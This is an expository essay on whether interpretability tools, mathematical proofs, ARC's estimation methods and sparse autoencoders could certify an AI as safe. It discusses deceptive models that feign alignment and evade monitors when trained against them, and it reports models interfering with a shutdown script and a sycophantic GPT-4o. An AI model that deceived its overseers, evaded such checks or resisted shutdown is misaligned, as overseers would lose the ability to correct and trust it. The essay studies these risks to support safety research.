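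Olah also wanted understanding to change how people build AI. He thought machine learning was in roughly the position of someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood, and who might not know what to worry about in a bigger bridge. Developers could even use interpretability during training, to reward a network for reaching its answers in the right way. He and his co-authors had already warned that the network might fool researchers by learning to look right in their interface. MIRI made the same objection in point 27 of its essay.

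Olah's most radical idea was an AI that never acts, which he called a microscope. Developers would train a network to predict a large body of data, then read out what it had learned and leave people to decide what to do with the knowledge. A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would let linguists look up everything the network had implicitly learned about language instead of producing translations. He agreed that such systems would probably lose out to ones that act, and he was betting mostly on the other uses. But the post suggests that a coalition with a strong lead might rely on microscopes for quite some time, perhaps long enough to gain a decisive advantage. That would be a pivotal act in which the AI supplied only knowledge. Soares's complaint about plans that nobody can check would be weaker in this case, but people would have to extract an enormous amount of knowledge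 from the network.

Daniel Filan, reviewing the post about a year later, looked for evidence in Go. Programs stronger than the champion AlphaGo had been freely available for a couple of years. Players had learned a lot from watching the programs' moves, but as far as he knew, nobody had yet learned anything new about Go by looking inside them.

### Turning a network back into code

Olah was optimistic because he believed researchers could translate a network into human-readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, and the work might mean inspecting every neuron. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked what it would mean for such a translation to be faithful. Gabriel Goh, who worked on Olah's team but did not claim to speak for him, replied that the readable version should be able to replace the original with no loss of accuracy.

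Even a translation that matched the original network on every test would not be enough to certify an AI, because it could still leave out something that the network does in one situation in a billion. An AI waiting for the right moment to turn on its operators might do so in only one situation.

Olah expected neural networks to become easier to interpret as they improved, at least for a while. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing, he thought, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so their concepts are muddled. Stronger networks have clearer concepts, and he had found the image-recognition network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He guessed that this trend would stop around human level, after which concepts would remain clear but become increasingly alien. On this account, interpretability is useful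 up to AGI and perhaps not very far beyond it. An AI that could devise a pivotal act when its operators couldn't would be at the edge of that range or past it.

Olah and Yudkowsky both expected AIs to develop alien concepts eventually, but they differed over how hopeless it would be to understand them. When a commenter asked about AlphaGo Zero, which had taught itself Go without human games, Olah said he could only speculate. He hoped that people could still understand such a system's abstractions with effort, and that the effort would rise gradually as the abstractions became stranger.

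Filan thought the evidence for this was weak. Even if an AI used concepts that people would find easy to understand, people might be unable to recover those concepts from its neurons. Human brains use human concepts, for example, but neuroscientists can't identify them from the brain's wiring.

Olah accepted that his work might stall and turn out not to help with more powerful systems. In its favour, he said he thought nobody in 2013 had expected so much progress on understanding image networks, and that many people had believed really understanding them was impossible. His first three years or so had involved a lot of dead ends. He added that he was "probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism", and these remarks do not amount to a promise that interpretability could certify an AI.

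### What the tools would have to do

*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) gives the clearest statement of what interpretability would need to achieve. Hubinger starts from a view close to MIRI's. He argues that without tools that show how training changes an AI's internals, developers would have to get those internals right on the first try, and he is very sceptical that humanity can do that with almost anything. Unlike MIRI, he thinks people can build the tools.

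He distinguishes between what he calls best-case and worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency means researchers can pick a component and explain what it does, while worst-case transparency means they can tell whether something exists anywhere in the network. Safety is mostly a worst-case question, since an AI is safe only if no part of it is dangerous.

He also asks whether a tool is robust to training, meaning that its reports stay true after developers have trained a model on them. If they train a model until the tool reports that the model no longer cares about gold coins, the model should really have stopped caring. MIRI's point 27 is about tools that fail this test.

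Finally, he separates deceptive models from the rest. By "deceptive" he means that a model understands something of its own training and plays along to look aligned, not just that it can lie. These distinctions give him eight levels. He expects the later ones to be harder, although he doubts that progress will be so orderly.

| Level | What researchers could do | Holds for deceptive models? |
|---|---|---|
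| 1 | Explain most of the important parts of a trained network | No guarantee |
| 2 | Explain how those parts developed during training | No guarantee |
| 3 | Train a part to have some property and still trust the tool's report on it | No guarantee |
| 4 | Tell whether a property exists anywhere in the network | No |
| 5 | Explain how such a property arose during training | No |
| 6 | Train the whole network to have or lack a property and still trust the report | No |
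| 7 | Detect such properties, and how they arose | Yes |
| 8 | Train such properties in or out and still trust the report | Yes |

In 2022 he described progress on level 3 as essentially nonexistent. Level 8 is his "holy grail". Level 7 is very hard because the researchers' opponent is a deceptive model that could be as clever as a person, or cleverer. Gradient descent may also undermine a tool, but in small, simple steps that people could learn to follow. A deceptive model would not even need to know how the tools worked. It could resolve to act aligned until something very weird happened, such as a pivotal act, and only then reconsider.

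Certifying a finished AI that might be deceptive therefore requires level 7. Level 8 is unnecessary, because auditors who recognise a deceptive AI can discard it without knowing how to fix it. Levels 4 and 5 aren't enough by themselves, since those tools work only on honest AIs and nobody could tell whether the AI was honest. However, Hubinger asks for reliable answers at every level, while a certificate needs only better than even odds. If most candidates were safe to begin with, a tool that partly achieved level 7 could be enough.

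Hubinger thinks level 6, which he calls the tipping point where solving alignment comes within reach, may offer an easier route. Developers would use their tools before any deception emerged, to train away something it requires, such as planning far ahead. This fails if a model can become deceptive in another way, and he notes that a model with a short planning horizon might still cooperate with later versions of itself. A pivotal act presumably also requires planning far ahead, so developers would have to find something that deception requires but the act does not.

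### Anthropic's hopes and dates

Anthropic came closest to promising a certificate in its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It hoped that researchers would eventually review a network as programmers review code, and either find what was unsafe or provide strong guarantees of safety. It presented this work as one part of a portfolio of safety research. Olah's *Interpretability Dreams*, from the same year, described superposition as one obstacle. A network in superposition stores more features than it has neurons, and researchers can't make claims about everything in the network, as they would like to, until they can separate those features.

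In an April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a true "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He meant a scan with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem in a state-of-the-art model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He also gave Anthropic's goal of reaching the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The bet is a forecast about very advanced AI if the field stays on its current course, while the goal is one company's target and doesn't mention very advanced AI. As of October 2026, Anthropic has three to fifteen months left to meet the goal, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year.

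Meeting the goal would not necessarily produce a certificate. Taken literally, a tool that detects "most" problems could miss nearly half of them. Suppose such a tool passed every safe AI and nearly half of the unsafe ones. If half of all candidate AIs were safe, about two-thirds of those that passed would be safe. If only 5 in 100 were safe to start with, about one in ten of those that passed would be. An optimist could therefore use the tool as a certificate when MIRI could not, even if they agreed completely about how well it worked, because they would disagree about how many candidates were safe to start with.

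Amodei's comparison with medicine also assumes that treatment doesn't make the problem harder to detect. A doctor can scan a patient, prescribe a drug, and scan again to see whether it is working, because tumours don't adapt to evade the scanner. If developers kept adjusting a model's training until its scan came back clean, the model might learn to evade the scan. They would therefore need a tool that was robust to training in Hubinger's sense.

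Amodei conceded that AI was ahead of interpretability. He thought a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, at least three years before the earliest date in his bet. He was very concerned about deploying such systems without better interpretability, and called it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. He proposed more research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China. He thought the export controls could give democracies a one- or two-year lead, and that they might use part of it to work on interpretability. If both of his forecasts were right, that lead would be too short to close the gap, but he also argued that every advance in interpretability would help, even if it did not fully catch up.

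He opposed a law making companies perform these scans, at least for now, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. Anyone defining a certificate today would have the same problem.

### Researchers who expect less

Some people in AI safety had doubted the whole approach for years. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 essay, argued that nearly anything people want to do with interpretability is probably better done some other way. The essay applied this especially to detecting deception, the use that interpretability's supporters cared about most.

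The doubts carried more weight when Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind took up some of them in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He used to accept the argument that only a look inside an AI can show whether it is aligned, because a sufficiently clever AI can say whatever its supervisors want to hear, while faking its thoughts seems much harder. He now thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Interpretability tools miss things and introduce errors, and nobody has an independent record of what a network is really thinking to check them against. Networks also seem to contain a long tail of odd special-purpose rules. Nanda guesses that deception would be found in the tidier part of the network, but he can't be sure.

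By high reliability, Nanda tentatively means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. The certificate that MIRI's leading figures have in mind would require far less, so someone could accept the claim in Nanda's title and still hope for one. A harder problem is his view that people learn little from failing to find misalignment, because a certificate would mostly rest on searches that find nothing. He is fairly optimistic, though, that interpretability could demonstrate that an AI is misaligned.

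On the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, Nanda gave an example of how easily researchers misread a result. Researchers had altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and they appeared to have edited a fact. Later work suggested that they had added a very strong new record and left the old one in place. If someone told the altered model that they loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, it would answer Rome. A developer who used the same method to remove knowledge of biological weapons might only have covered it up.

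By then Nanda considered the most ambitious version of his field probably dead. He wanted interpretability to find deceptive AI "mediumly reliably", as one of several safeguards. *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him from the interview as saying he no longer thinks interpretability can guarantee that an AI isn't being deceptive, and doubts that anything else can. The podcast's introduction suggests that picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should help people muddle through. How much it helps depends heavily on whether the tools always miss the same concepts. An AI would struggle to hide a plan with many steps if the missed concepts varied, but it could hide the plan in those concepts if they were always the same, a possibility Wiblin himself raised.

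In late 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was changing direction, partly because of disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a method for listing a network's concepts. The team would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would work on problems that matter for safety, measuring progress on tasks researchers can check today. It would start with the simplest methods, such as asking the model questions or reading its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and invent new ones only when those failed. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model detected that it was being tested, where a simple way of adjusting activations had worked better than more complex methods.

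In an earlier case, some models interfered with a script that was about to shut them down while they were doing maths problems, and people worried that they were trying to preserve themselves. Nanda told Wiblin that a colleague read the models' chains of thought and found that they were confused about which instruction took priority. When the colleague told them that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the resistance fell to zero. This simple method didn't require examining activations, but it relied on the models writing down their reasons, which a model with something to hide might not do.

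Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott went further in 2025 and called the search for mechanisms inside AI a "misguided quest". They argued that a system this complex may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Hendrycks favours studying broad patterns across a network's activations. Asked whether that approach might change his forecast, Nanda said he had already allowed for it. He would be shocked if probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, could give more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models. An AI about to perform a pivotal act would be a new generation of model in a very unfamiliar situation. Nanda still likes probes, which he described to 80,000 Hours as a boring technique that actually worked.

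### The case for continuing to aim high

Christopher Potts of Stanford wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) for a meeting organised by Anthropic and Goodfire. In it, he replies to the claim that complex networks can have no useful explanation. He observes that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on explaining. If current kinds of explanation don't work, he would look for better ones.

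Potts conceded in August 2025 that he still had no success story in safety to point to. His test case is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, interpretability tools neither detected the problem nor identified its cause. If his own livelihood depended on judging the risk from a model, Potts would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long run, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise. He therefore expects interpretability to matter most in the kind of situation MIRI has in mind, but he doesn't claim that it will be ready.

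Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older ambition more directly in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (late 2025). He thinks full understanding is still worth pursuing, partly because it could distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour, such as that a model is scheming or that it merely looks that way. He also expects real understanding to carry over better than methods tuned to current models if future AI is very different from today's. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a similar complaint about DeepMind's new approach, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had them. This is a good reason to fund ambitious research, but it doesn't help a laboratory that is about to run a dangerous AI and needs to know when a breakthrough will come.

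One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a new system from that part and leave out the 0.1% where deception might be hiding. Another commenter agreed in principle, but said that existing explanations covered tiny parts of a model and accounted for roughly 20 to 50% of those parts. Another worry, which Soares shares, was that harmless-looking pieces might combine into something harmful.

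A different commenter proposed a much weaker requirement, arguing that any capable AI that is close to aligned will know that people want it aligned, and will either help them or fake its cooperation. Interpretability would then only have to show whether the level of deception is high and rising or low and falling, which wouldn't require a full account of the network. This is the most promising way to make certification easier, but it would still have to work on an AI that was faking, which is level 7 in Hubinger's scheme.

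### How much interpretability has to carry

Nanda and MIRI both support interpretability research, but neither expects it to make superintelligence reliably safe. Nanda sees three choices: refrain from creating superintelligence, use weaker AIs to research better methods, or deploy it without fully reliable safeguards and "roll the dice". MIRI now campaigns for the first. The second resembles the pivotal act that Ngo suggested and Yudkowsky rejected in 2021.

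Nanda has more hope for systems that are powerful but not yet superintelligent, where he wants to combine interpretability with behavioural tests and with other AIs that read a model's chain of thought. Even a mediocre detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the others. Suppose again that 5 in every 100 candidate AIs are safe, and that a detector passes all of those and a fifth of the rest. An AI that passes has about a 21% chance of being safe. If a second detector is equally good and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, an AI that passes both has about a 57% chance of being safe, so two rather poor detectors together have produced a certificate. If the same AIs fool both detectors, the chance stays at 21%.

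Deception tends to produce the second result, because an AI that understands its situation and wants to pass has a reason to beat every test at once. MIRI's argument is about such an AI. One commenter on Nanda's post compared safeguards to extra pieces in chess, since even a brilliant player can lose after starting without a queen. The reply was that a chess program trained on normal games is poorly prepared for that handicap, whereas a superintelligence would have learned about a world that already contained interpretability tools.

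The other disagreement is about how suddenly AI will become dangerously capable. If it happens gradually, researchers can correct their tools from one model to the next, and interpretability is one source of evidence among several. If one system leaps far ahead, as Soares assumes, the certificate has to rest almost entirely on interpretability tools that have worked only on weaker AIs. Some of Olah's supporters acknowledged this problem from the beginning. In a comment on Hubinger's 2019 post, Rohin Shah argued that people build useful things that do what they want by understanding how the parts work, so a better understanding of AI should make it safer. He added that he did not expect this outlook to be very accurate if AI's abilities arrived in a jump.

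## Mathematical proofs about small trained networks

A mathematical proof would be the strongest evidence anyone could have about an AI, though MIRI's leading figures don't ask for one. Unlike any test, a theorem about every possible input would cover the inputs on which a deceptive AI would stop pretending, so the AI would gain nothing by recognising a test. But it is hard to find the right theorem, or to prove anything at all about a large network.

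### What the theorem would be about

Near the end of *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a 2021 chat, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He saw proof as the most powerful tool for constraining intelligent systems, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, however hard it was to find. A 500-line program could rapidly check all 38,000 theorems in Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, and an early AI theorem prover could already prove 56% of them. Omohundro wanted developers to deploy only systems with proven limits on their behaviour, starting with very conservative limits, and eventually to use hardware that would run only programs with such a proof.

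Yudkowsky replied, "What kind of theorem? What the heck would it say?" Engineers can prove that rounding errors in a network's arithmetic stay below some bound, and Omohundro said this typically takes only about twice as much computing as doing the arithmetic carelessly. But nobody is worried that rounding errors will make an AI kill people. Yudkowsky described a "type-gap" between what people can prove, which concerns numbers in a computer, and what they want to ensure, which concerns what a mind is trying to do in the world.

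Omohundro's example was a robot butler that must not leave the premises. Suppose its engineers prove that the software never drives the robot forward when its calculated position is within a metre of the garden wall. If a satellite error puts that position off by ten metres, the robot can roll into the street even though the theorem is true. The engineers could include the satellite receiver in their model and prove something stronger, but the new theorem would depend on their description of the receiver. That may be good enough for keeping a butler on the premises, since a garden's boundary is easy to express as coordinates. Nobody knows how to express "does not harm the family" that way, and no number in a trained network is labelled as the robot's intention.

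The two men agreed on more than this suggests. Omohundro thought that large networks trained by gradient descent would be dangerous if scaled up, and he hoped the field would quickly abandon them, which it has not done. He also wanted to stay well away from unconstrained agents, because he believed many valuable tasks don't need them. He counted nanosystem design among the tasks that people could formalise and constrain. That would cover Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act, if anyone could write down what makes a nanosystem safe.

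### How understanding shortens a proof

Some tasks have no type-gap, because the desired result has an exact definition. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied one such task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small networks to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks were transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but with only one layer. On average they were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

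The simplest way to prove such a network's accuracy is to try every input. Four numbers with 64 possible values each make about 16.8 million sequences, few enough for a computer to test. But the count grows very quickly with length and vocabulary. A language model might have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so an input of ten tokens, shorter than most sentences, has 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possibilities. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need more than 200 billion times the age of the universe.

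A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that their networks solve the task in two steps. First, the attention mechanism gives much more weight to larger numbers. Raising a number by one multiplies its share of the attention by about 3.4. The network then copies whatever it attended to. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and removing the part of the attention mechanism that tracks position leaves the accuracy almost unchanged.

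With this structure, a proof can skip most of the inputs. Because attention produces a weighted average, the researchers could show that they only needed to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. If the network is right on every such sequence built from the numbers in a longer list, it must be right on that list too. That leaves at most about 260,000 combinations to check. To reduce the checking further, they examined parts of the network separately instead of checking combinations of three, and assumed that whatever they had not worked out would combine in the most damaging way.

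| Proof | What it uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | Nothing about the mechanism | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | The division of the network into separate paths | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| Check the parts separately | The whole account of the mechanism | About 2 million | 70.2% |

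The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the guarantee falls because a shorter proof omits more and relies on worst-case assumptions about what it omits. The guarantee in the last row also depends on a careful method of adding two parts together, without which it drops to 34.9%. Some of the 102 proof strategies guaranteed almost nothing.

A 95.31% guarantee on 16.8 million sequences still allows nearly 790,000 failures, which is far too many for safety because a deceptive AI needs only one. The method can in principle handle any formally defined measure of performance, so researchers could measure the worst failures instead of the average. They would still need an extremely tight bound, and in these experiments tight bounds required more computation.

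The more serious obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Their networks calculate attention by multiplying several grids of numbers. Replacing the final product with one simple pattern introduces only a small error. But when the researchers simplified each grid separately and assumed the leftover errors would combine as badly as possible, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

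For example, if a calculation contains 100 errors of size 1, they add up to 100 in the worst case, but if their signs are random, they typically add up to about 10. A proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can show why the errors don't all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short, human-readable reason exists. This is a more precise form of Hendrycks's worry about networks too complex to explain. The problem appeared in a network with a single layer, and the tools that researchers use on larger models also leave unexplained remainders.

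For now, compact proofs have a more modest use in testing explanations of how networks work. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues got tighter bounds for networks that more closely matched their description of the mechanism. The tightness of a bound can therefore indicate how good the explanation behind it is, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a test for explanations that researchers reached by other means. Such a test would provide the independent check that Nanda found missing, but only where someone can complete the proof.

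### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested that future work might aim for a reasoned estimate of the typical case instead of a guarantee about the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their project, now works mainly on such estimates. A certificate needs only better than even odds, so a good enough estimate could replace a proof.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of what an estimate might achieve. Suppose developers want to know how often their AI will set off a detector for catastrophic outputs. They look inside the system and learn that the detector fires only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of all three is then one in 10¹⁸. Finding this by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ trials, but someone who knew the structure could measure the three conditions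 separately with about three million.

The estimate is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If an AI that wanted a catastrophe could bring about all three together, the true chance might be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The explanation must therefore include every such connection between the conditions. The estimate is also for how often the detector fires, and ARC acknowledges that an AI smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it. ARC treats this as a separate problem, but for certification it is another instance of the type-gap.

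ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output. The estimate would be at least as accurate as one made by running the network on random inputs for the same computing time. The original conjecture had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closed it by requiring one explanation to support good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network. ARC also hopes that finding the explanation will take no longer than training the network did, so that safety would at most double the total time.

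ARC expects these explanations to be as incomprehensible to people as the networks they explain, and an algorithm would turn them into numbers. This avoids Yudkowsky's worry about alien concepts, since no person has to recognise the concepts. The operators would instead have to trust the algorithm, based on cases where they could check it.

ARC has had its clearest success on untrained networks. Its researchers had found that looking inside a model worked better than naive sampling for estimating the chance of rare outputs. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, they then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random parameters. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports estimates for such networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. In some cases the method matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.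 It could sometimes estimate the chance of an event to within 30% when the event was a hundred times too rare for sampling to detect with a similar amount of computation.

This method assumes that the activations roughly follow a bell curve. Training creates more specific patterns, and the method would need to be given the ones to track. ARC hopes eventually to train networks on its estimates, so that a network would learn to avoid a rare disaster even if it never occurred in training. MIRI's objection to training against a detector would apply here too, since training could favour networks for which the estimate was wrong.

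The results on trained networks are much more limited. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Its researchers understand the 10-parameter network, which handles lists of two. They deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the signs and sizes of its parameters, very close to the measured rate. They think they "more-or-less" understand a 32-parameter network that handles lists of three and is right 98.5% of the time.

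The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, including a memory of 16 neurons. It reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers found that, roughly speaking, five of the neurons keep track of the largest number so far, in some cases with one number left out. Most of the other eleven have too many connections to separate in this way. The researchers used the idea of tracking the largest number to build a network by hand that scores 99%, but they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to their own. They also couldn't work out from the parameters why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time.

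Several readers of *AlgZoo* attempted the challenge. One fitted a simple formula that accounted for over 99% of the variation in the activations of four neurons. Another found that disabling almost any neuron badly damaged the network's accuracy, and described two overlapping spirals in its activations that encode the answer. He was asked in reply whether this could become an estimate of accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the parameters and not just observed. He said he was getting close, but he had not yet produced one.

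By the dimensions Gross and colleagues give, their networks have about 8,300 parameters, far more than the one ARC could not fully explain. ARC failed on a smaller network partly because it set a harder target. A loose guarantee is enough for a proof, but ARC wants an estimate as accurate as random trials that use the same amount of computation. For full understanding, it also requires that the explanation leave no more coincidences unexplained than training could have put there. The task Gross and colleagues studied, finding the largest of four numbers, also has a very tidy solution. Parameter counts are therefore a poor guide to difficulty, but today's largest models have trillions of parameters and do far more than compare numbers.

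In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director writes that he can see OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solve most of the random maths problems he gives it, but cannot predict that success rate by analysing how the model works. He thinks explanations that would allow such a prediction very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding one is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

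### Proving things about a model of the world

Another group of researchers wants to prove safety without understanding the AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the AI or a particular output meets the specification, or at least proves an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. The proposal, which Omohundro co-wrote, is in effect a detailed answer to Yudkowsky's question about what the theorem would be.

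The answer is convincing for narrow tasks. A machine that makes DNA could come with a proof that it can't produce any pathogen on a given list, since anyone can write the list down. The authors admit that harm in general is much harder to define, and that a capable AI may exploit any difference between the definition and what people meant. An alternative would be to require that a chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs, which is the problem interpretability researchers are trying to solve.

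The authors also consider the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. This problem is worse for a pivotal act because nobody has performed one, so there are no outcomes to compare with the model's predictions. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough because, as the authors note, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn by observation. They suggest representing human behaviour as a set of possibilities and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. For a pivotal act, that set would have to include whatever people might do to stop it.

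They give three replies to the objection. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, then a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 1,000 steps and a 1-in-1,000 chance of error at each, the guaranteed probability of safety is only about 37%. Raising it to 50% would require an ε below about 1 in 1,450. The formula is sound, but someone has to estimate ε, and for steps nobody has taken, that estimate would be largely a matter of judgement.

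Their second reply is that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which suggests that accurate enough world models are possible. That may well be true, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, and the operators need one they can check. If the AI wrote it out, they would have to trust the AI or find a way to confirm what it wrote.

Finally, they argue that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is their best reply, and it also applies to interpretability. Anyone who trusts a tool for reading an AI's thoughts assumes that the tool will keep working during the pivotal act. Writing an assumption down lets other people criticize it but doesn't give them a way to test it.

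### What could be proved about a pivotal act

Proofs could cover parts of Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act, in which self-replicating machines destroy graphics processors. Engineers might prove that the AI's computer can send designs only to a checking program, and that this program rejects any design without a valid proof. They might also prove, given a model of the machines' chemistry, that each machine stops copying itself after a fixed number of generations. If the model is right, that limit would hold even if the AI wanted everyone dead, so people could rely on it without interpreting the AI's internals.

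But the limit must be loose enough for the act to succeed. Forty doublings turn one machine into about a trillion, and a limit that lets the machines reach every graphics processor in the world would probably let them reach every person too. So the engineers would need a theorem about what the machines do when they meet a human body. That theorem would depend on a model of how the machines behave in an open environment where nobody had tested them, and on a specification with no gap that a hostile designer could exploit.

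If engineers were unsure of either, the danger would depend heavily on whether the AI was looking for such gaps. An AI that wanted the act to go well might still make a mistake, but it would not search for a design that satisfied the proof and killed people anyway. No existing method can prove which kind of AI the engineers have, so for a network of useful size they would have to judge its aims from weaker evidence, including whatever they could learn from its activations.

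## Listing a network's concepts with sparse autoencoders

An auditor trying to learn a network's aims from its activations could start by listing the concepts those activations represent. She could then look for worrying ones, such as betrayal, and check when the network used them. Examining neurons one at a time doesn't produce such a list, because most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things.

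Since 2023, researchers have mainly used sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The largest dictionaries have millions of features, including some that respond to lying and treachery. But for certifying an AI as safe, the features missing from a dictionary matter at least as much as the ones in it.

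### Three concepts in two dimensions

Neurons mix concepts because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied superposition in tiny networks trained on invented data (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). They chose the features themselves, so they knew which ones the data contained. Each network had to compress a list of feature values into a smaller set of numbers and then reconstruct the list.

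Suppose a network has three features to represent but only two activations to store them in. It could give two features an activation each and drop the third. Or it could treat the two activations as coordinates in a plane and give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. It would then store a feature at strength 1 by moving the point one unit in that feature's direction. It would read the feature back by measuring how far the point lies in that direction and replacing negative values with zero.

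If only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The network zeroes the negative ones and recovers the list perfectly. If the first two are both active at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the network recovers both features at half strength. If all three are active at strength 1, they cancel out and the network recovers nothing.

So the scheme works well when features rarely occur together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 1 in 100 cases where any is active. If each is active half the time, they coincide in more than half of those cases. Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern when they gave networks five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at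 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Real networks have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer with thousands of activations could hold an enormous number of features that hardly interfere with one another.

In the three-feature example, neither activation can be interpreted by itself. The first, for example, is 1 for one feature and −½ for each of the other two. Superposition also makes simple detectors less reliable. If someone collects activations from deceptive text and flags anything that points in a similar direction, unrelated features will partly trigger the detector because their directions overlap.

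Elhage and colleagues wanted to undo superposition for safety reasons, because a full list of a network's features might let researchers show, for example, that it has no machinery for deliberate deception. The team thought it very unclear how far their results from toy networks would apply to real ones. Penalising activations during training prevented superposition in the toy networks but made them perform worse. A language model stores facts about people whose names make up much less than one in a million words of its training text, and without superposition it would need far more neurons to represent them all. Most later work has therefore left training unchanged and tried to find the feature directions in the trained model.

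### How a sparse autoencoder works

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the standard method, which they applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer. Call the activations at one point in the text x. An encoder turns x into a strength for each feature in the dictionary:

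fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ and bᵢ are numbers that the encoder learns for feature i, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions, dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the recorded activations:

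loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second penalizes the use of features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Including the length of dᵢ stops the autoencoder from avoiding the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. When λ is small, the autoencoder rebuilds the activations accurately but uses too many features at once for anyone to read the result. Raising λ reduces the number of features used but makes the rebuilt activations less accurate.

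The sparsity penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how active features are. Suppose a single feature is active with true strength a, and its direction has length 1. The loss is then (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = a − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out at 0.9, and a feature of strength 0.1 comes out at zero. The penalty therefore erases faint features, and an auditor can't assume that a dangerous thought would appear as a strong feature.

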